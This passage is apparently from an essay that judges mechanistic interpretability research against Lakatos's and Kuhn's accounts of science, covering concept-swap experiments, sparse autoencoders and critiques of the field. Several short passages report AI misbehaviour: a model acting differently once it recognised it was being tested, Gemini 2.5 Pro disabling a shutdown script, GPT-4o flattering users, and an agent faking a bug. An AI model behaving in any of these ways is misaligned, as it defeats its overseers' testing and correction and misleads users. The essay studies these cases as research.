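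For each word in the model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. By definition, then, these directions affect what the model says. According to the workspace theory, the model also uses them to reason silently, which the definition does not guarantee.

For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected the direction for "spider" in the middle layers. When the team replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 70 per cent in the two larger ones.

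The theory also predicts where a swap should make no difference. The team gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Seven other passages gave much the same pattern. This test is harder than the one with the spider because an intervention that disrupted everything would have failed it.

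The boldest prediction was that, if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. The team interrupted unfinished tasks with a request to reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the reflections, which discussed principles such as honesty. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

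This is the closest interpretability has come to a successful prediction like that of Neptune, but training a model on thoughtful passages about honesty might make it more honest whether or not it has a workspace. Removing words such as "honest" could undo the improvement in either case. A better test would compare this training with training on equally ethical text that, according to the theory, should not make the model more honest.

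It is also unclear which predictions came before the results. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscience theory, and Anthropic invited their comments on the report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the report was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. The order matters less under Zahar's definition, because the team built the lens from the model's words and not from its silent reasoning.

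Parts of the theory are flexible enough to be a problem by Lakatos's standard. Gurnee and colleagues say that "automatic" tasks, such as continuing a passage, do not need the workspace, but they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need it. They suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it, which would make the claim true by definition. In another experiment, they swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and number swaps did badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them. Either explanation is ad hoc until someone tests it separately.

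The success also falls short of a complete explanation of the model, since the workspace never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some of the credit belongs to neuroscience, since Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says the brain theory inspired much of the work.

The article *J-Space* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already reported hidden reasoning, planned rhymes and multilingual processing in an earlier Claude model, and asks what is different this time. Anthropic used a new method and found the same three things in a different model. This repetition is in the programme's favour because it suggests that the findings are accumulating, although the same company did both studies.

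### Patches to sparse autoencoders

SAEs have needed many repairs. The penalty that keeps most features inactive also made early SAEs underestimate how strongly the others activated. Researchers responded by giving each feature a threshold, or by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. In larger dictionaries, one feature often split into several narrower ones. A general feature could also develop gaps. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive for "short" because another feature already covered that word. To address these problems, researchers designed SAEs that learn dictionaries of several sizes at once.

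These repairs were sensible, but most only let SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Nanda's team, which designed some of the new versions, later wrote that it was unclear how to interpret this measure. The team's prediction that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar data had also mostly failed.

SAEs did lead to some discoveries. One project found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. Strengthening these features made the model invent facts when it should have said it didn't know, or claim ignorance on easy questions. This was a successful prediction about particular features, but gives little reason to believe that an SAE can find all of a model's features.

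A patch can also be progressive. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so the idea that every feature is a single direction had to change. The revision led to the new prediction that moving the activations around the circle would change a model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the team's experiments supported it.

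The table shows how the verdict changes with the choice of hard core.

| Proposed hard core | Successful predictions | Patches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks contain mechanisms people can understand | Refusal, concept swaps, reflection training | Few, because it rules out so little | Progressive, but nearly impossible to refute |
| Features are directions in the activations | Refusal, concept swaps | Features with several dimensions | Progressive, with exceptions |
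| A sparse dictionary can recover all the features | No clear case in a large language model | Successive SAE designs | Degenerating |

When a specific hard core fails, a defender of interpretability can always fall back on a broader one. This saves the programme, but each time the defender promises less.

### Two waves and a crisis

Thomas Kuhn, another philosopher of science, focused more on how researchers behave. In his account, they normally share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards. As problems that they can't solve within the paradigm build up, they lose confidence in it. Kuhn called this a crisis, and it ends when most of them adopt a new paradigm.

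Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the idea that representations combine linearly, although people often say the field is too young to have one. He divides its history into two waves, in an account he admits is "vague and handwavy". From about 2012 to 2021 researchers mostly studied neurons, until polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. Sharkey finds that crisis curious because neuroscientists had been describing mixed selectivity since about 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition and SAEs. He thinks it entered its own crisis in 2025, when Google DeepMind published its negative results.

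His list of unsolved problems includes finding a satisfactory definition of a feature and working out what it means for a representation to extend over several layers. He suggests that a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which his team helped to develop. This method divides a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and each input should need as few of them as possible. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change how the network processes text that doesn't depend on that fact.

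Parameter decomposition gives up features as the basic unit but keeps the assumption that networks contain understandable mechanisms. Because the parts must add up to the network's original parameters, the method can't miss a mechanism in the way that an SAE can miss a feature. When Sharkey wrote, however, the method solved the old problems only in theory, and it did not yet work well enough on large networks to test whether it solved them in practice. The renewed interest in single neurons in 2026 does not fit his sequence well, since it revived the unit of the first wave.

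### Degeneration as a number

Pollanen also uses the model of follow-up studies to test numerically whether a programme is degenerating. A programme is degenerating if its "progress ratio" is 1 or less. This ratio is the chance that a follow-up to a true finding is also true, multiplied by Λ, which is power divided by the false-positive rate. In Pollanen's example of candidate genes, the chance of a true follow-up is 0.10 and Λ is 7, so the ratio is 0.7. The share of significant findings that are true starts at 12.5 per cent and falls to 8.1, 5.4 and 3.7 per cent over three rounds of follow-up studies. If half the follow-ups to true findings were true, the ratio would be 3.5 and the share would rise towards 83 per cent.

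Nobody knows these values for interpretability as a whole, but we can work out a rough answer for automated interpretability scores. In many settings, SAE features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. A high score therefore has a Λ of about 1 as evidence that the network has learned a feature. The chance that a follow-up is true is less than 1, so the ratio is also less than 1, and a programme that relied on these scores alone would be degenerating.

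Pollanen acknowledges that the ratio measures only reliability. Lakatos also cared about whether a theory had stopped producing ideas and whether its defenders adjusted it after each failure. A project that catalogued features for single words could have a very high ratio, since nearly every entry would be correct, and still never predict anything surprising. A more adventurous programme might make many false claims but also correctly predict something as surprising as the existence of Neptune.

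### Is the quest misguided?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) attacks the broadest assumption. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could condense an advanced model's behaviour into a paragraph, because its weights take up terabytes. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A shorter explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

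They add that over a decade of work has produced almost no returns. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument about size is convincing against a complete explanation of a model, but much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, such as refusal, which may not depend on most of the weights. As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, much as the work on refusal does. They reject the search for detailed mechanisms but keep something close to the assumption that features are directions, so part of the dispute is about what to call interpretability.

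*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers several kinds of sceptic. Potts co-authored AxBench, so he knows the disappointing results on SAEs well. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study much harder systems without giving up. This is only partly reassuring, because people designed the training process but not the mechanisms it produced.

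Potts gives examples to answer critics who say that interpretability has not improved AI. In one, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising a network's features to design a better image classifier. Potts concludes that there is very little room to deny that interpretability helps, but he also counts informal analysis of how models behave as interpretability, a definition so broad that it almost guarantees his conclusion.

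Potts is more critical about safety, where he says he can't yet point to a success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or solve the problem. Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. He also reminds discouraged researchers that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. This is Feyerabend's point about deadlines, and it is fair, but it would apply equally to a programme that never recovered.

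### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

A better safety example appeared soon afterwards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its existing alignment tests, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than SAE features. It might have contained something that itself caused misbehaviour, which Nanda's team considers unlikely but says researchers should check for.

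The team used this case in late 2025 to explain its change of direction. It had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and would now work on problems that matter for safety, using the simplest method that works. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team wants each project validated on a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective is one example.

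The team answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?" and says that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. By Lakatos's account, that is a retreat from an ambitious hard core. But the team also wants researchers to state what an intervention should do before trying it, and not to rely on interpretability's own measures of success. This is close to what Lakatos asked for, and many SAE papers did not do it.

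Usefulness is a different standard from Lakatos's. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that the prompt hadn't made clear which instruction took priority, and clarified it. The model then always allowed the shutdown. The team had confirmed a prediction, but without looking inside the network, so the result is no evidence that networks contain understandable mechanisms. A team that accepts any method that works may do valuable research, but it no longer has a theory of networks to which Lakatos's test could apply.

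The team also lets researchers choose a proxy task after exploring the data. That is reasonable if they don't yet know how the test will turn out. If they choose a task because their method already does well on it, this is another form of circular analysis.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the new approach appealing but "quietly broken". One commenter on the team's post, citing Newton and Darwin, argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by their uses. The team recommends exploring for about two weeks, then looking for a task that confirms the findings, and extending the time at most once if there isn't one. This rule supplies the deadline that Feyerabend thought Lakatos's account lacked. It also has the weakness he described, because a strict deadline can end research that would have succeeded later. Such a deadline could have ended the genome-wide search for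 depression variants in 2013. The team allows more time for slow experiments and accepts that it may miss some breakthroughs. It thinks some researchers should continue with open-ended work, but its members disagree about how much priority to give it.
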